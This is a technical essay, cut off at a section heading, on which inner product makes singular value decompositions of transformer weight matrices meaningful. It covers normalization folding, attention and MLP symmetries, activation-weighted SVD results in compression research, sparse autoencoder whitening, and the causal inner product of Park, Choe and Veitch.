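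Some models apply two norms whose metrics conflict. In Gemma 3, the norm after a sublayer uses the dot product on the sublayer's output before the output gain D_out, which would make the ordinary SVD of W_out the right one. The next layer's norm uses the dot product on the stream, which favours the SVD of D_out W_out. The two SVDs generally give different directions unless the output gains all have the same size. Because the network computes both lengths, the normalization argument alone does not decide between the two dot products. The stream's dot product is the better choice for studying what later layers receive.

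In OLMo 2, the sublayers read the stream without normalizing it, so none of their reading matrices restricts A. A single norm before the unembedding is still enough to restrict A at every layer, because the skip connections carry the same coordinates from the first layer to the last. To use a different rotation for each block, Ashkboos and colleagues had to insert an extra d × d matrix into every skip connection.

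The most serious challenge comes from models without normalization. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, removed normalization from all four sizes of GPT-2. They replaced the standard deviation with a fixed average in one layer norm at a time and fine-tuned the model after each step. Replacing every standard deviation at once broke the model irreparably. GPT-2 small ended with a loss of 3.080 on held-out web text, compared with 3.013 for a control fine-tuned with its layer norms in place. For GPT-2 XL, the losses were 2.505 and 2.480.

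Every matrix that reads the stream in these models acts on it linearly, apart from a constant. The network can therefore absorb any invertible A, as Cain describes, and the normalization argument does not single out an inner product. Yet the new models predict almost as well as the originals, and Baroni and colleagues consider the internals similar enough for the new models to stand in for the originals, with caution. If the directions that matter are much the same in both, it is odd for the justification of the dot product to depend on normalization, which the new models lack.

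The division does matter in the original models. Researchers often estimate a head's direct effect on the logits by holding the final divisor fixed. In GPT-2 small, Baroni and colleagues found that the average error of this estimate was 49% of the average effect. When fine-tuning the new models, they added a loss term for stability that pushed the standard deviation of the final stream vector towards the same value at every position. These vectors should therefore still lie near a sphere in the original coordinates. An argument for the old metric based on this would rely on the activations rather than on the normalization.

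Baroni and colleagues also discuss Dynamic Tanh, a replacement for normalization that applies tanh(αx) to each coordinate separately. With this function, the next matrix can undo a linear change only if the change reorders the coordinates or flips their signs. The stored axes are then special, and using an SVD that mixes them would need a justification.

### What a well-defined decomposition leaves open

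If the premises hold for a particular model, the ordinary SVD of its folded weights does not depend on arbitrary choices in the checkpoint. Other decompositions share this property. When the stream changes to Qx, the second-moment matrix C = E[xxᵀ] changes to QCQᵀ, so a weighted SVD with G = C⁻¹ gives the same directions before and after. The same is true of G = W_UᵀW_U, which measures a vector by its effect on the logits, if G has full rank. Both metrics transform correctly under every invertible A, so they would also work in a model without normalization. The normalization argument is a good reason not to use the raw coordinates for questions about the function, but it gives no reason to prefer either the dot product or a metric computed from the activations or the output.

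The dot product has a concrete meaning in an RMSNorm model. On the sphere of normalized vectors, WD gives its longest output at √d v₁. This does not show that the model ever produces a vector near that point.

A well-defined direction also need not be one that the model uses. The stream can hold many more nearly orthogonal directions than it has dimensions, as Wang notes, while an SVD returns at most d exactly orthogonal ones. Suppose a matrix reads two features along the unit vectors f₁ and f₂, and writes them along orthonormal vectors u₁ and u₂:

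M = u₁f₁ᵀ + u₂f₂ᵀ

If f₁ᵀf₂ = 0.1, the input singular directions of M are f₁ + f₂ and f₁ − f₂, with singular values of about 1.05 and 0.95. These directions are the same however we rotate the stream, so they are well defined, but each mixes the two features and lies more than 40° from both.

Interventions are a better test. Wang combined the composition scores of all the heads in a model to find a two-dimensional subspace of the stream. In six models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, deleting this subspace removed 82–96% of the ability to continue a repeated sequence. PCA on the activations did not find it. A score based on the stream's dot product can therefore pick out directions that matter a great deal. But Ahmad and colleagues found that a direction with a singular value of 22 was almost irrelevant to the task they studied. Both results hold whether or not the metric is well defined.

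### Inside an attention head

The same reasoning applies to the vectors inside a component. A head's output stays the same when we replace W_V with B W_V and W_O with W_O B⁻¹, for any invertible B. In GPT-2, the attention scores also stay the same when we multiply the queries by B and the keys by B⁻ᵀ.

*Complete Characterization of Gauge Symmetries in Transformer Architectures* (Wang and Wang, 2026) proves that standard attention has no further symmetries except reordering the heads, as long as the weight matrices have full rank and the attention patterns are flexible enough. In GPT-2 small, which has 144 heads with 64 inner dimensions each, this freedom accounts for 2 × 64² × 144, or about 1.18 million, dimensions of the parameter space.

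Such a space has no fixed inner product. If we choose B = (W_VW_Vᵀ)^(−1/2), the rows of BW_V are orthonormal and all its singular values equal 1. The head behaves as before, but the SVD of its value matrix no longer ranks directions. Individual coordinates inside the head are just as arbitrary. Kim proves that deleting one changes the OV product by a matrix whose Frobenius norm, depending on B, can take any value at or above the product's smallest nonzero singular value.

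Theus and colleagues therefore treat the OV and QK products as the canonical description of a head, and these are the matrices to decompose in a model like GPT-2. Kim gives an example of a measurement that depends on the separate factors. In a sentiment classifier, Kim multiplied the query weights of each head by a number and divided the key weights by the same number, which changed no predictions. Kim then ranked the heads by the size of their gradients and used the ranking to choose 22 heads to remove from each version. The two selections differed in four heads, but accuracy after removal was 50.92% in one version and 94.84% in the other. The ranking used gradients rather than singular values, but both depend on the factorization in the same way.

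In grouped-query attention, several query heads share one key matrix and one value matrix. *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (2026) points out that any rescaling must then be the same for the whole group, and this also applies to a general B. Each query head still has its own OV and QK products, so the advice does not change.

Rotary position encodings restrict the freedom of queries and keys much more. The distance-dependent rotation R between W_Qᵀ and W_K turns a set of two-dimensional planes, each at its own rate. The inverse change to the keys can now cancel a change to the queries only if that change commutes with R at every distance. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) proves that this leaves only rotations and rescalings within each plane. A head with 64 inner dimensions has 32 planes, each with one angle and one scale, so 64 free numbers remain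 out of 4,096. *GaugeQuant* (2026) rotates these inner spaces to make models easier to compress, but it does not rotate queries and keys because so little freedom remains.

The planes are therefore a real part of the head's structure. Let Q_p and K_p be the two rows of W_Q and W_K that belong to plane p, let φ_p be the plane's rate of rotation, and let J be a quarter turn. At distance n, the matrix between the two tokens is

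Σ_p [cos(nφ_p) Q_pᵀK_p + sin(nφ_p) Q_pᵀJK_p]

The remaining freedom changes none of the matrices in this sum. At distance zero, the sum reduces to W_QᵀW_K, the matrix that Franco and colleagues decompose. Its singular vectors can combine planes that rotate at different rates, so an important term at distance zero may not remain a single term at longer distances. Decomposing the sum plane by plane instead gives a long list of small pieces, because each matrix has rank at most two.

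With query-key norms, the argument for RMSNorm on the stream also applies to each head's inner space. According to *QK-Normed MLA* (2026), common implementations compute the Euclidean length of a query or key separately for each head but share the gains among heads. The only changes of basis for the queries that can still leave the model's output unchanged are scaled rotations, and the gains and rotary encodings rule out most of these. All scaled rotations preserve the input singular directions of W_Q. In Qwen3, which has query-key norms, the SVD of the query matrix alone is therefore well defined up to an overall factor, whereas in GPT-2 it is arbitrary. The factor can change without a matching change to the keys because, as *Large Language Models without QK-Normalization* proves, multiplying a token's vector by a positive number has no effect on its query if we ignore ε.

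But the QK product becomes less informative, because it describes only the numerator of the attention score. The values usually have neither rotary encodings nor normalization, so nothing singles out an inner product on their inner space, and the OV product is still the right matrix to decompose.

### Inside an MLP

In an MLP, the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately, so the neurons form a preferred basis. For GELU, the nonlinearity in GPT-2, Theus and colleagues list reordering the neurons as the only symmetry. Reordering is an orthogonal change, so it does not affect the singular values of W_in or its singular directions in the stream. Each neuron's scale is also fixed, since GELU(2z) is not 2 GELU(z). But the dot product on the neuron space gives every neuron equal weight, including neurons whose columns in W_out are so small that they barely affect the stream. A diagonal metric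 that accounts for this would be more suitable for some questions.

With ReLU, doubling a neuron's input doubles its output. We can therefore multiply a row of W_in and its bias by any positive number, and divide the matching column of W_out by the same number, without changing what the layer computes. The scale of each neuron is arbitrary, and the SVD of W_in depends on these scales.

Most recent models have gated MLPs, in which this problem affects only some of the matrices. A SwiGLU block computes

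W_down(SiLU(W_gate x) ⊙ W_up x)

where SiLU is another smooth nonlinearity. It fixes the scale of the rows of W_gate, so the folded W_gate has a well-defined SVD. The other branch is linear. As Kim shows, we can multiply row j of W_up by c_j and divide column j of W_down by c_j, independently for each neuron. If we make one c_j very large, the top input singular direction of W_up approaches the reading direction of neuron j. We can choose any neuron for this whose row is not zero, and the network's output will not change. Folding the layer-norm gain does not help, because it fixes the metric only on the stream side.

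One remedy is to choose each c_j so that the row of W_up and the column of W_down have equal length, as Kim does when balancing paired weights. Equivalent checkpoints then give the same singular directions. But this choice is still a convention, because neither length measures how often the gate lets the neuron's signal through.

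## Inner products taken from the activations

One has to run the model on text to learn how often an MLP gate opens or which directions the residual stream occupies. An inner product computed from the resulting activations ranks a matrix's directions by how much output they produce on the inputs the matrix receives. Most of the evidence about such inner products comes from research that uses them to compress language models.

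### The activation-weighted SVD

Suppose we want to replace W with a matrix W′ of rank k whose outputs stay as close as possible to the originals. If C = E[xxᵀ] is the second-moment matrix of the vectors x that W receives, the mean squared error is

E‖(W − W′)x‖² = tr((W − W′)C(W − W′)ᵀ) = ‖(W − W′)C^(1/2)‖²

where the last norm is the Frobenius norm. This is the error that the weighted SVD minimizes when G_in = C⁻¹ and G_out = I, so the best W′ comes from keeping the first k terms of the SVD of WC^(1/2) and multiplying on the right by C^(−1/2). Abbasi, Thrash and colleagues (2026), in *Zero Sum SVD*, prove that the remaining error is exactly the sum of the squared singular values of the dropped terms.

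The output directions have a simple meaning. They are the eigenvectors of

(WC^(1/2))(WC^(1/2))ᵀ = WCWᵀ = E[yyᵀ]

which is the second-moment matrix of the outputs y = Wx. So the output directions u_i are the principal components of the outputs, computed without subtracting the mean, and σ_i is the root-mean-square size of the output along u_i. One can therefore get the decomposition by collecting the matrix's outputs on some text and running PCA on them. The i-th term of the decomposition is u_iu_iᵀW, and the best rank-k approximation is U_kU_kᵀW, where the columns of U_k are the first k output directions. Parkina and Rakhuba (2025), in *COALA*, prove that this formula holds even when C has no inverse.

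On the input side, the reading directions are r_i = Wᵀu_i / σ_i and the activation directions are v_i = Cr_i. Writing out the second formula gives

v_i = E[(r_iᵀx) x]

The vector v_i is an average of the inputs, weighted by how strongly each one drives the i-th term. It can contain components that W maps to zero but that tend to occur together with components that affect W's output. A list of tokens made from r_i therefore shows what triggers the term, while a list made from v_i would also include what usually occurs with the trigger.

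As with any metric, the singular values and output singular vectors don't depend on the choice of square root, because (WS)(WS)ᵀ = WCWᵀ for any square matrix S with SSᵀ = C. SVD-LLM, a compression method from 2024, uses a triangular Cholesky factor. *SVD-LLM V2* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2025) uses the eigenvectors of C scaled by the square roots of its eigenvalues, and *CARE* (2026) uses the symmetric root. The input singular vectors of WS do depend on the choice, so they need converting before they are compared with token embeddings.

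### What whitening does to the weights

Researchers often call this method a "whitened SVD", and the name invites a mistake. Whitening the activations means replacing x with z = C^(−1/2)x, which has the identity as its second-moment matrix. The output is then

y = Wx = (WC^(1/2))z

so the weights get the opposite factor. Whitening shrinks the activations along high-variance directions and enlarges the weights along those directions to compensate. It therefore moves high-variance directions up the list. If W = I and C = diag(100, 1), for example, the whitened activations are equally large along both axes, but the matrix to decompose is diag(10, 1), which puts the first axis on top. Applying C^(−1/2) to the weights as well would give diag(0.1, 1) and reverse the order.

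Published papers use "whitening" inconsistently. *Bayesian Fine-tuning in Projected Subspaces* (Dubovik, Marszałek et al., 2026) correctly multiplies the weights by C^(1/2), but calls that matrix the "forward whitener" of the inputs, a name that belongs to C^(−1/2). *KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding* (Laus, Verdun et al., 2026) uses "whitening" for a transform that decorrelates the components but leaves their variances unequal. If that transform is a rotation, it doesn't change the singular values or directions of the weights.

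### Why folding no longer matters

Let x̂ be the normalized stream vector and C its second-moment matrix. The folded matrix WD receives x̂, while the raw matrix W receives Dx̂, whose second-moment matrix is DCD. The second-moment matrices of the two outputs are

(WD)C(WD)ᵀ  and  W(DCD)Wᵀ

which are equal. So raw and folded weights give the same output directions, singular values and terms, provided one measures the activations at the point where the matrix in question receives them. The reading directions also agree once converted, with r for the raw matrix becoming Dr for the folded one. Centering the weights makes no difference either, since Px̂ = x̂ after a LayerNorm.

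LayerNorm's bias β adds a constant Wβ to the outputs of the raw matrix but not to those of the folded one. One can correct for this by leaving β out when measuring C, or by first subtracting the mean activation vector, which removes any constant.

In the two-coordinate example, W has rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), and folding in the gain (3, 1) gives WD with rows (6, 1) and (3, 2). Suppose the second-moment matrix before the gain is diag(1, 9), so that the second coordinate is typically three times as large as the first. (A real RMSNorm would make the two mean squares add up to 2, but rescaling C only rescales the singular values.) Multiplying WD by diag(1, 3) gives

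[[6, 3], [3, 6]]

with singular values 9 and 3 and a top output direction at 45°. For the raw weights, the second-moment matrix after the gain is diag(3·1·3, 1·9·1) = diag(9, 9). Multiplying W by 3 gives the same matrix as before.

Pairing the weights with activations measured on the wrong side of the gain changes the answer without raising an error in code. Using the folded weights with activations measured after the gain counts the gain twice, and the top output direction comes out at 29.5°. Using the raw weights with activations measured before the gain omits the gain, and the direction comes out at 60.5°.

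The plain SVD of the raw weights also had its top output direction at 45°, but only because this data is spread evenly after the gain. If the data had been spread evenly before the gain, the activation-weighted SVD would have matched the plain SVD of the folded weights, at 29.5°. Each plain SVD is thus the activation-weighted SVD under a particular assumption about the data, which one can test by measuring C.

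Other powers of C do not have the same invariance. Parkina and Rakhuba describe a family of decompositions that use WC^(α/2), where α = 0 gives the plain SVD, α = 1 the activation-weighted SVD, and α = 2 a fine-tuning method called CorDA. A researcher who chooses α = 2 still has to decide whether to fold. In the example, the top output direction is then at 45° for the raw weights and 60.5° for the folded ones, even when each matrix has the correct C. This happens because a change of coordinates turns C into ACAᵀ, and squaring that does not give AC²Aᵀ unless A is orthogonal.

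### Attention heads and MLPs

A head with OV matrix M and attention weights a_ij outputs Σ_j a_ij Mx̂_j, which is M applied to the weighted average Σ_j a_ij x̂_j. To preserve the head's output, C should therefore be the second-moment matrix of these averages rather than of the single-token vectors x̂_j. The two matrices can differ greatly, because a head that spreads its attention over many tokens averages away most of what distinguishes them, and its C then mostly reflects what the tokens have in common.

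For a QK matrix M, the natural quantity is the size of the attention scores. If we draw the two positions independently, the mean squared score is

E[(x̂_iᵀMx̂_j)²] = tr(MCMᵀC) = ‖C^(1/2)MC^(1/2)‖²

so the matrix to decompose is C^(1/2)MC^(1/2), as the earlier rule for QK matrices gives with G = C⁻¹. Real pairs of positions come from the same text, so their vectors are not independent, and this is only an approximation. There is also a reason to treat the two sides differently. Subtracting a fixed vector m from every key-side vector lowers all the scores of position i by x̂_iᵀMm, and the softmax cancels the change. If we ignore rotary position encodings, we can therefore use the covariance matrix on the key side, with the mean removed, but not on the query side.

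In gated MLPs, the activation metric makes the SVD of W_down, but not that of W_up, independent of the arbitrary factors c_j that rescale the rows of W_up and the columns of W_down. These factors don't change the outputs of W_down, so they don't change its activation-weighted SVD. They do change the outputs of W_up, and its SVD changes too because the activation metric keeps the ordinary dot product on the output side.

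### Evidence from compression

Storing a rank-k matrix as two thin factors takes k(m + n) numbers instead of mn. For a square matrix, saving 20% of the numbers therefore means dropping 60% of the terms, which makes compression a demanding test of which terms matter. *Zero Sum SVD* and *SVD-LLM V2* report perplexities on WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles, for two models with 20% of their parameters removed in this way:

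| Method | Treatment of the input | OPT-6.7B | LLaMA-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | | 10.86 | 5.68 |
| Plain SVD | dot product | 66,275 | not reported |
| ASVD (2023) | one scale factor per coordinate | 82.00 | 11.14 |
| SVD-LLM (2024) | full C | 16.04 | 7.94 |
| SVD-LLM V2 | full C, more accurate arithmetic, varying ranks | 13.46 | 7.12 |
| Zero Sum SVD | full C, terms chosen by predicted effect on the loss | 11.40 | 6.74 |

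When compressed with the plain SVD, OPT-6.7B predicted worse than uniform guessing among its roughly 50,000 tokens. SVD-LLM removed the same number of parameters and left a usable model, so the inner product probably accounts for nearly all of that difference. ASVD's diagonal metric, which scales each coordinate by a factor based on its typical size, already recovers most of it. This comparison uses the plain SVD of the stored weights. A plain SVD of the folded weights, which the table does not include, could do better or worse.

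The later improvements come from changes other than the choice of inner product. In *SVD-LLM V2*, giving each matrix its own rank lowered the perplexity of LLaMA-7B only from 7.94 to 7.91, while a more accurate computation of the same decomposition lowered it to 7.43. Zero Sum SVD keeps the same inner product and uses gradients of the loss to decide how many terms to drop from each matrix. *LACE-SVD* (2026) starts from the activation-weighted SVD and adds corrections for accumulated error.

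The singular values are comparable only within a matrix. When Abbasi and colleagues removed the terms with the smallest singular values across all of LLaMA-7B, keeping 60% of the parameters, perplexity rose to 32,750, compared with 11.4 when they used their own rule to choose which terms to remove. A singular value measures the size of one matrix's output, and outputs of the same size can matter much more in some parts of the model than in others.

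*Cross-Layer Subspace Coupling for LLM Compression* (Khilar, 2026) compares error in the weights with error in the matrices' outputs. It tests a method that chooses subspaces for all layers jointly on the attention output matrices of Pythia 1.4B. Measured with the dot product on weights, the method's error was 37.2% lower than SVD-LLM's. But its error in the matrices' outputs was about three times as large as SVD-LLM's, and so was the model's perplexity, at 159.14 against 50.17.

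Truncating every matrix optimally still doesn't guarantee a good model. *SVD-Surgeon* (2026) reports that SVD-LLM raised the perplexity of OPT-1.3B from 14.62 to 17.82 with 20% of the parameters removed, 47.79 with 50% and 4,206.70 with 80%. Perplexity can also understate the damage. *GA-SVD* (Tang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) found that SVD-LLM hurt performance more on tasks where the model has to write an answer, such as the programming test MBPP, than on the multiple-choice test MMLU. In *SVD-LLM V2*'s results for LLaMA-3 8B, SVD-LLM lowered average accuracy on six classification tasks from 0.61 to 0.54, and accuracy on the GSM8K maths problems from 0.45 to 0.31.

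Good compression does not require C⁻¹ either. *SigmaScale* (Lavrinovics, Letizia and colleagues, 2026) learns a scale factor for each row and column by minimizing an activation-based error. It was competitive with closely related SVD methods on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B. Parkina and Rakhuba used decompositions with α = 0, 1 and 2 to choose starting points for fine-tuning a small Llama 3 model. Average accuracy was 75.4, 75.5 and 75.4, respectively, so the metric hardly mattered here.

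### From compression to interpretation

The perplexities in the table are good evidence about which part of the output a model needs, but they don't help us decide whether individual directions, such as the third singular direction, mean anything. The compressed matrix U_kU_kᵀW depends only on the space that the first k output directions span. For a square matrix with 4,096 rows, a 20% saving keeps 1,638 directions, and we could rotate them among themselves in any way without changing the compressed model. The perplexities would therefore be the same even if each direction were an unreadable mixture.

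We should also expect the activation-weighted SVD to mix features that occur together, because principal components are uncorrelated by construction and a model's features need not be. Suppose a matrix writes two features along orthonormal directions u₁ and u₂, equally often and equally strongly. If the features have any positive correlation, however weak, the top output direction is u₁ + u₂, at 45° to both. This differs from the plain SVD, which mixed two features when their reading directions overlapped.

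Independent features can also mix in this way if the mean is not subtracted. If each feature has strength 1 on a random 10% of tokens and 0 elsewhere, its mean square is 0.1 and the mean product of the two features is 0.01, so the top direction is again u₁ + u₂. The mixing is much weaker when the frequencies differ. If the first feature is active on 10% of tokens and the second on 5%, the top direction is only 5.7° from u₁, and subtracting the mean reduces that angle to zero.

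### Whitening in sparse autoencoders

The closest work to an interpretability test of this metric uses sparse autoencoders (SAEs), small networks that learn a long list of features and reconstruct each activation vector from only a few of them. In *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, Sarawatula and Klindt (2026) trained SAEs on activations from Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, with and without whitening. Training on whitened activations means using C⁻¹ as the inner product, here with the mean removed. The SAE then encodes activations that have equal variance in all directions, whereas applying the same metric to weights promotes the high-variance directions.

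They tested two types of SAE. A ReLU SAE pays a penalty for the total strength of its active features, while a Top-K SAE keeps a fixed number of them. They scored both types on how well a single feature can stand in for a known concept (sparse probing), how well removing features eliminates a spurious correlation, and how selectively removing features affects one class of inputs:

| Score | ReLU | ReLU, whitened | Top-K | Top-K, whitened |
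|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | 0.757 | 0.812 | 0.754 | 0.809 |
| Removing spurious correlations | 0.176 | 0.271 | 0.311 | 0.304 |
| Selective removal | 0.021 | 0.098 | 0.141 | 0.152 |
| Explained variance | 0.813 | 0.772 | 0.837 | 0.794 |

Whitening improved sparse probing for both ReLU and Top-K SAEs but made reconstruction slightly worse. It improved the two removal scores for the ReLU SAEs, while the changes for the Top-K SAEs were not statistically significant. Even with whitening, the ReLU SAEs scored lower on both than the Top-K SAEs did without it. Part of the ReLU gain may come from sparsity rather than geometry, because whitening changes the scale of the data, so the same penalty setting can produce a different number of active features. Sparsity is less likely to explain the improvement in sparse probing, which is equally large when the number of active features is fixed.

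This is modest evidence that C⁻¹ is a better inner product for finding concepts than the dot product on stored coordinates. The evidence doesn't carry over directly to weight matrices, because an SVD has to return directions that are orthogonal under its metric, and an SAE does not.

### Dependence on the text

An activation-weighted SVD depends on the text used to compute the activations as well as on the matrix. Small changes to the sample of text have little effect on the compressed model. In *SVD-LLM V2*, using different or additional samples from WikiText-2 changed the perplexity of the compressed LLaMA-7B by at most 1%.

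Measuring C on a different kind of text matters much more. With C measured on WikiText-2, SVD-LLM's 20% compression raised LLaMA-7B's perplexity on WikiText-2 by 40%, from 5.68 to 7.94. On C4, a collection of web pages, perplexity more than doubled, from 7.34 to 15.84. *Different Prompts, Different Ranks* (Zhu, Mi and colleagues, 2026) tested every pairing of several datasets and found that performance always dropped when the text used to measure C differed from the test text. Specialized collections such as MathQA, a set of maths problems, generalized worst.

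Parkina and Rakhuba's results also suggest that C alone fits the sample too closely. They added a penalty on the ordinary weight error, which amounts to replacing C with C + μI, and a small Llama model's accuracy rose on all seven tasks, by 0.8 to 2.8 points, though some of these gains are within the margin of error.

The choice of dataset may do less harm to interpretation. Zhu and colleagues used gradients to estimate how important each term of an attention output matrix was on different datasets. The highest-ranked terms were important on every dataset, and the differences were among lower-ranked terms. But they compared the importance of fixed terms, not the singular directions that each dataset would produce. Anyone who labels a direction found this way can check it by recomputing C on a second dataset.

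### Very large coordinates

In some models, a few coordinates of the stream are far larger than the rest and can dominate C. Suppose an RMSNorm model has d = 768 and one coordinate accounts for half of the total squared length after normalization. Its mean square is then 384, while those of the other coordinates average about 0.5. If the coordinates are uncorrelated and the columns of the folded matrix have equal lengths, this coordinate produces half of the total squared output, all of it along a single direction, so the top singular direction would mostly describe this coordinate.

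Normalization limits how this can happen. Every normalized vector has squared length d, so a type of token that makes up 0.1% of the text can contribute at most 0.1% of the trace of C, however extreme its stream vectors are. For one coordinate to account for half the trace, it has to be large on at least half the tokens. If C were measured on the stream before normalization, a handful of extreme tokens could dominate it. The same is true for matrices such as W_out, whose inputs do not pass through a normalization in most models.

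If the large coordinate has nearly the same value on every token, its contribution to the output is nearly constant, and subtracting the mean activation m removes most of it. This replaces C with the covariance matrix C − mmᵀ. The covariance is also optimal for compression if we can adjust the bias, because with the best new bias, b + (W − W′)m, the remaining error is the weighted error under the covariance. The covariance is usually better for studying what a matrix distinguishes between, since a constant output doesn't help distinguish inputs. The second-moment matrix is right when the bias has to stay fixed. Checking the code can help identify which matrix a paper uses, because papers don't always use the terms strictly. *CARE*, for instance, calls the uncentered matrix a covariance.

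### Directions with almost no variance

The formula with C^(−1/2) fails if C is singular, and C is always singular in a LayerNorm model. The entries of a normalized vector sum to zero, so C**1** = 0. Even when C is invertible, very small eigenvalues cause large rounding errors. *SVD-LLM V2* tested the Cholesky-based method on two randomly chosen matrices from LLaMA-3 8B. The method raised an error on one, and on the other, with 60% compression, its loss was 5.98, compared with a theoretical minimum of 3.52.

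CorDA is equivalent in exact arithmetic to Parkina and Rakhuba's method with α = 2. In their fine-tuning experiment, however, CorDA reached an average accuracy of 60.9, while the version that avoids the inverse reached 75.4. A study may therefore find one metric worse than another because of numerical error.

The output directions u_i come from PCA on the outputs, which needs no inverse, so directions in which the data never varies don't affect them. The reading directions r_i = Wᵀu_i / σ_i are also easy to compute, but they can contain components along those unvarying directions. The data provides no evidence about these components, and in a LayerNorm model training can leave them at any value. The activation directions v_i = Cr_i don't contain them, because multiplying by C removes them.

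The usual remedy of adding a small multiple μ of the identity to C makes the result depend slightly on folding again, because the identity in raw coordinates is not the identity in folded coordinates. If μ is small enough, this mainly affects directions in which the data barely varies. Parkina and Rakhuba prove a bound on the change in the compressed matrix that is proportional to μ and inversely proportional to the gap between σ_k² and σ_{k+1}², so the choice of μ matters most when the last singular value kept and the first one dropped are nearly equal.

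### Rare but important inputs

The squared singular value is an average over tokens, so it equals how often a direction is active times its average squared strength when active. A direction that is active on one token in 10,000 gets a singular value 100 times smaller than an equally strong direction that is active on every token. A direction that detects a particular language or a request for dangerous information could therefore rank far down the list because it is rarely active.

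Zhu and colleagues split WikiText-2 into windows of 2,048 tokens and measured LLaMA-7B's perplexity on each one before and after compression. Compression raised perplexity by a similar amount in most windows but by far more in a few, even though the original model predicted those few well. They then trained a small router to choose which terms to keep for each prompt. With 60% of the parameters removed, the router lowered SVD-LLM's perplexity from 53.74 to 27.18, so some of the terms that SVD-LLM discards matter a good deal for particular prompts.

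A plain SVD doesn't discount rare inputs in this way, which is an advantage when looking for unusual behaviour. But it also doesn't distinguish them from directions that never occur. When someone already suspects what the rare input might be, measuring C on text where it appears frequently works better than either approach.

The frequency and size of activations also differ from their influence on the model's predictions. In *IO-SVD*, Abbasi, Thrash and colleagues (2026) point out that two approximations with equal reconstruction error can affect predictions very differently, depending on the output directions in which the error falls. Their method adds a metric on the output side and reached a perplexity of 6.41 on LLaMA-7B at 20% compression, compared with 6.74 for Zero Sum SVD.

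## Inner products taken from the model's output

The activation-weighted SVD still measures a matrix's output with the dot product, so it ranks a long vector that barely changes the model's predictions above a shorter one that changes them a lot. We could instead measure a head's output vector by its effect on the predictions. There are several ways to do this, and near the end of the network they differ mainly in how much weight they give each token in the vocabulary.

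### Measuring a written vector by its logits

Suppose a component adds a vector u to the residual stream, and we follow only its direct path to the output, skipping the later layers and holding the final norm's divisor fixed. The logits change by W_U u, where W_U includes the folded final gain. The squared length of this change is

‖W_U u‖² = uᵀW_UᵀW_U u

so measuring u by its logits means using the metric G_out = W_UᵀW_U. With G_in = I, the weighted SVD of an OV matrix M comes from the ordinary SVD of W_U M, which has one row per token. One doesn't have to form this tall matrix, because G_out^(1/2)M is only d × d and has the same singular values and input directions.

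Each output singular vector of W_U M is a list of token scores. Millidge and Black's method also ends with token scores, but it decomposes the weights first and multiplies by the token matrix afterwards. To compare the two, write the ordinary SVD of M as Σ s_i a_i b_iᵀ. Then

W_U M = Σ s_i (W_U a_i) b_iᵀ

Apart from the lengths of the score lists W_U a_i, this is an SVD of W_U M only if those lists are orthogonal to one another, which means a_iᵀG_out a_j = 0 whenever i ≠ j. This condition holds for every M only if G_out is a multiple of the identity. It can also hold for a particular M, for example when the a_i are eigenvectors of G_out. Even then, W_U multiplies each singular value by ‖W_U a_i‖, so their order can change.

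As a small example, suppose the stream has two coordinates and the vocabulary has three tokens, whose rows in W_U are (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1). Let M = diag(2, 1). The output singular directions of M are the two axes, and projecting them to tokens gives the scores (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1). The second token ties for first place in both lists. The SVD of W_U M instead gives, up to scale, (0.87, 1, 0.13) and (−0.61, 0.39, 1). The second token now leads only the first list, and the second list contrasts the third token with the first token. An SVD always makes these lists orthogonal, so their orthogonality is not evidence that the head has two separate functions.

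W_UᵀW_U has a flaw as a measure of effect. As *Predictive Geometry of Hidden Trajectories in Transformers* (2026) notes, softmax ignores any number added equally to all logits, but W_UᵀW_U treats such a shift as a large change. Centering the unembedding removes the shift. If |V| is the size of the vocabulary, w is the row of a token drawn uniformly from it, and w̄ is the average row, the metric becomes

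W_UᵀW_U − |V| w̄w̄ᵀ = |V| Cov(w)

In the example, the top list changes to (0.61, 0.39, −1), so the first token takes the lead from the second.

### The causal inner product

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, reached the same covariance matrix by thinking about concepts. They start from the observation that replacing every row w with Aw + b, and the final vector x with A⁻ᵀx, leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged. Training on those probabilities therefore can't single out an inner product on the rows. (This ignores the final normalization, which restricts A in a real model.)

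"The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models" proposes choosing an inner product that makes concepts orthogonal if they can vary independently. The words "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover every combination of gender and language, so male→female and English→French are "causally separable", while English→French and English→Russian are not. Each concept has a direction among the rows of the unembedding matrix. For male→female, it is the direction shared by differences such as "queen" minus "king" and "woman" minus "man".

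Finding the inner product directly would take thousands of concepts. Park, Choe and Veitch instead assume that separable concepts are uncorrelated for a word drawn uniformly from the vocabulary. For example, learning that the word is French tells us little about its gender. The assumption applies to the vocabulary, not to ordinary text, where French passages might be mostly about men. If there are also d mutually separable concepts whose directions form a basis, the inner product given by Cov(w)⁻¹ makes those directions orthogonal to one another.

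Cov(w)⁻¹ isn't the only inner product that makes the concepts orthogonal. A symmetric d × d matrix has d(d + 1)/2 free entries, and making d concepts orthogonal fixes d(d − 1)/2 of them. The remaining d numbers set the length of each concept's direction. Park, Choe and Veitch say they have no principle for choosing these lengths, and pick the values that give Cov(w)⁻¹, under which every concept has the same variance across the vocabulary. The choice matters little for checking whether two concepts are orthogonal, but it affects an SVD, which ranks directions by length. If we give one concept enough weight, it will dominate the top singular term of any writing matrix that affects it at all.

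They tested the inner product on LLaMA-2 7B with 27 concepts, including 22 from a set of word analogies and four based on language pairs. The directions for most pairs of concepts were nearly orthogonal, and many of the exceptions involved related concepts, such as two verb forms. They also used the inner product to turn the male→female direction into a vector to add to the final stream vector. After "Long live the", adding enough of this vector made "queen" the most likely next word and pushed "king" out of the top five.

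The intervention is better evidence than the orthogonality. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the same orthogonality appears practically everywhere, even where it shouldn't. This is roughly what one would expect in 4,096 dimensions, where two random directions typically have a cosine of only about 0.016. Park, Choe and Veitch say they don't address model parameters or middle layers, so using their inner product for an SVD of weights goes beyond what they tested.

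### Why one metric has an inverse and the other does not

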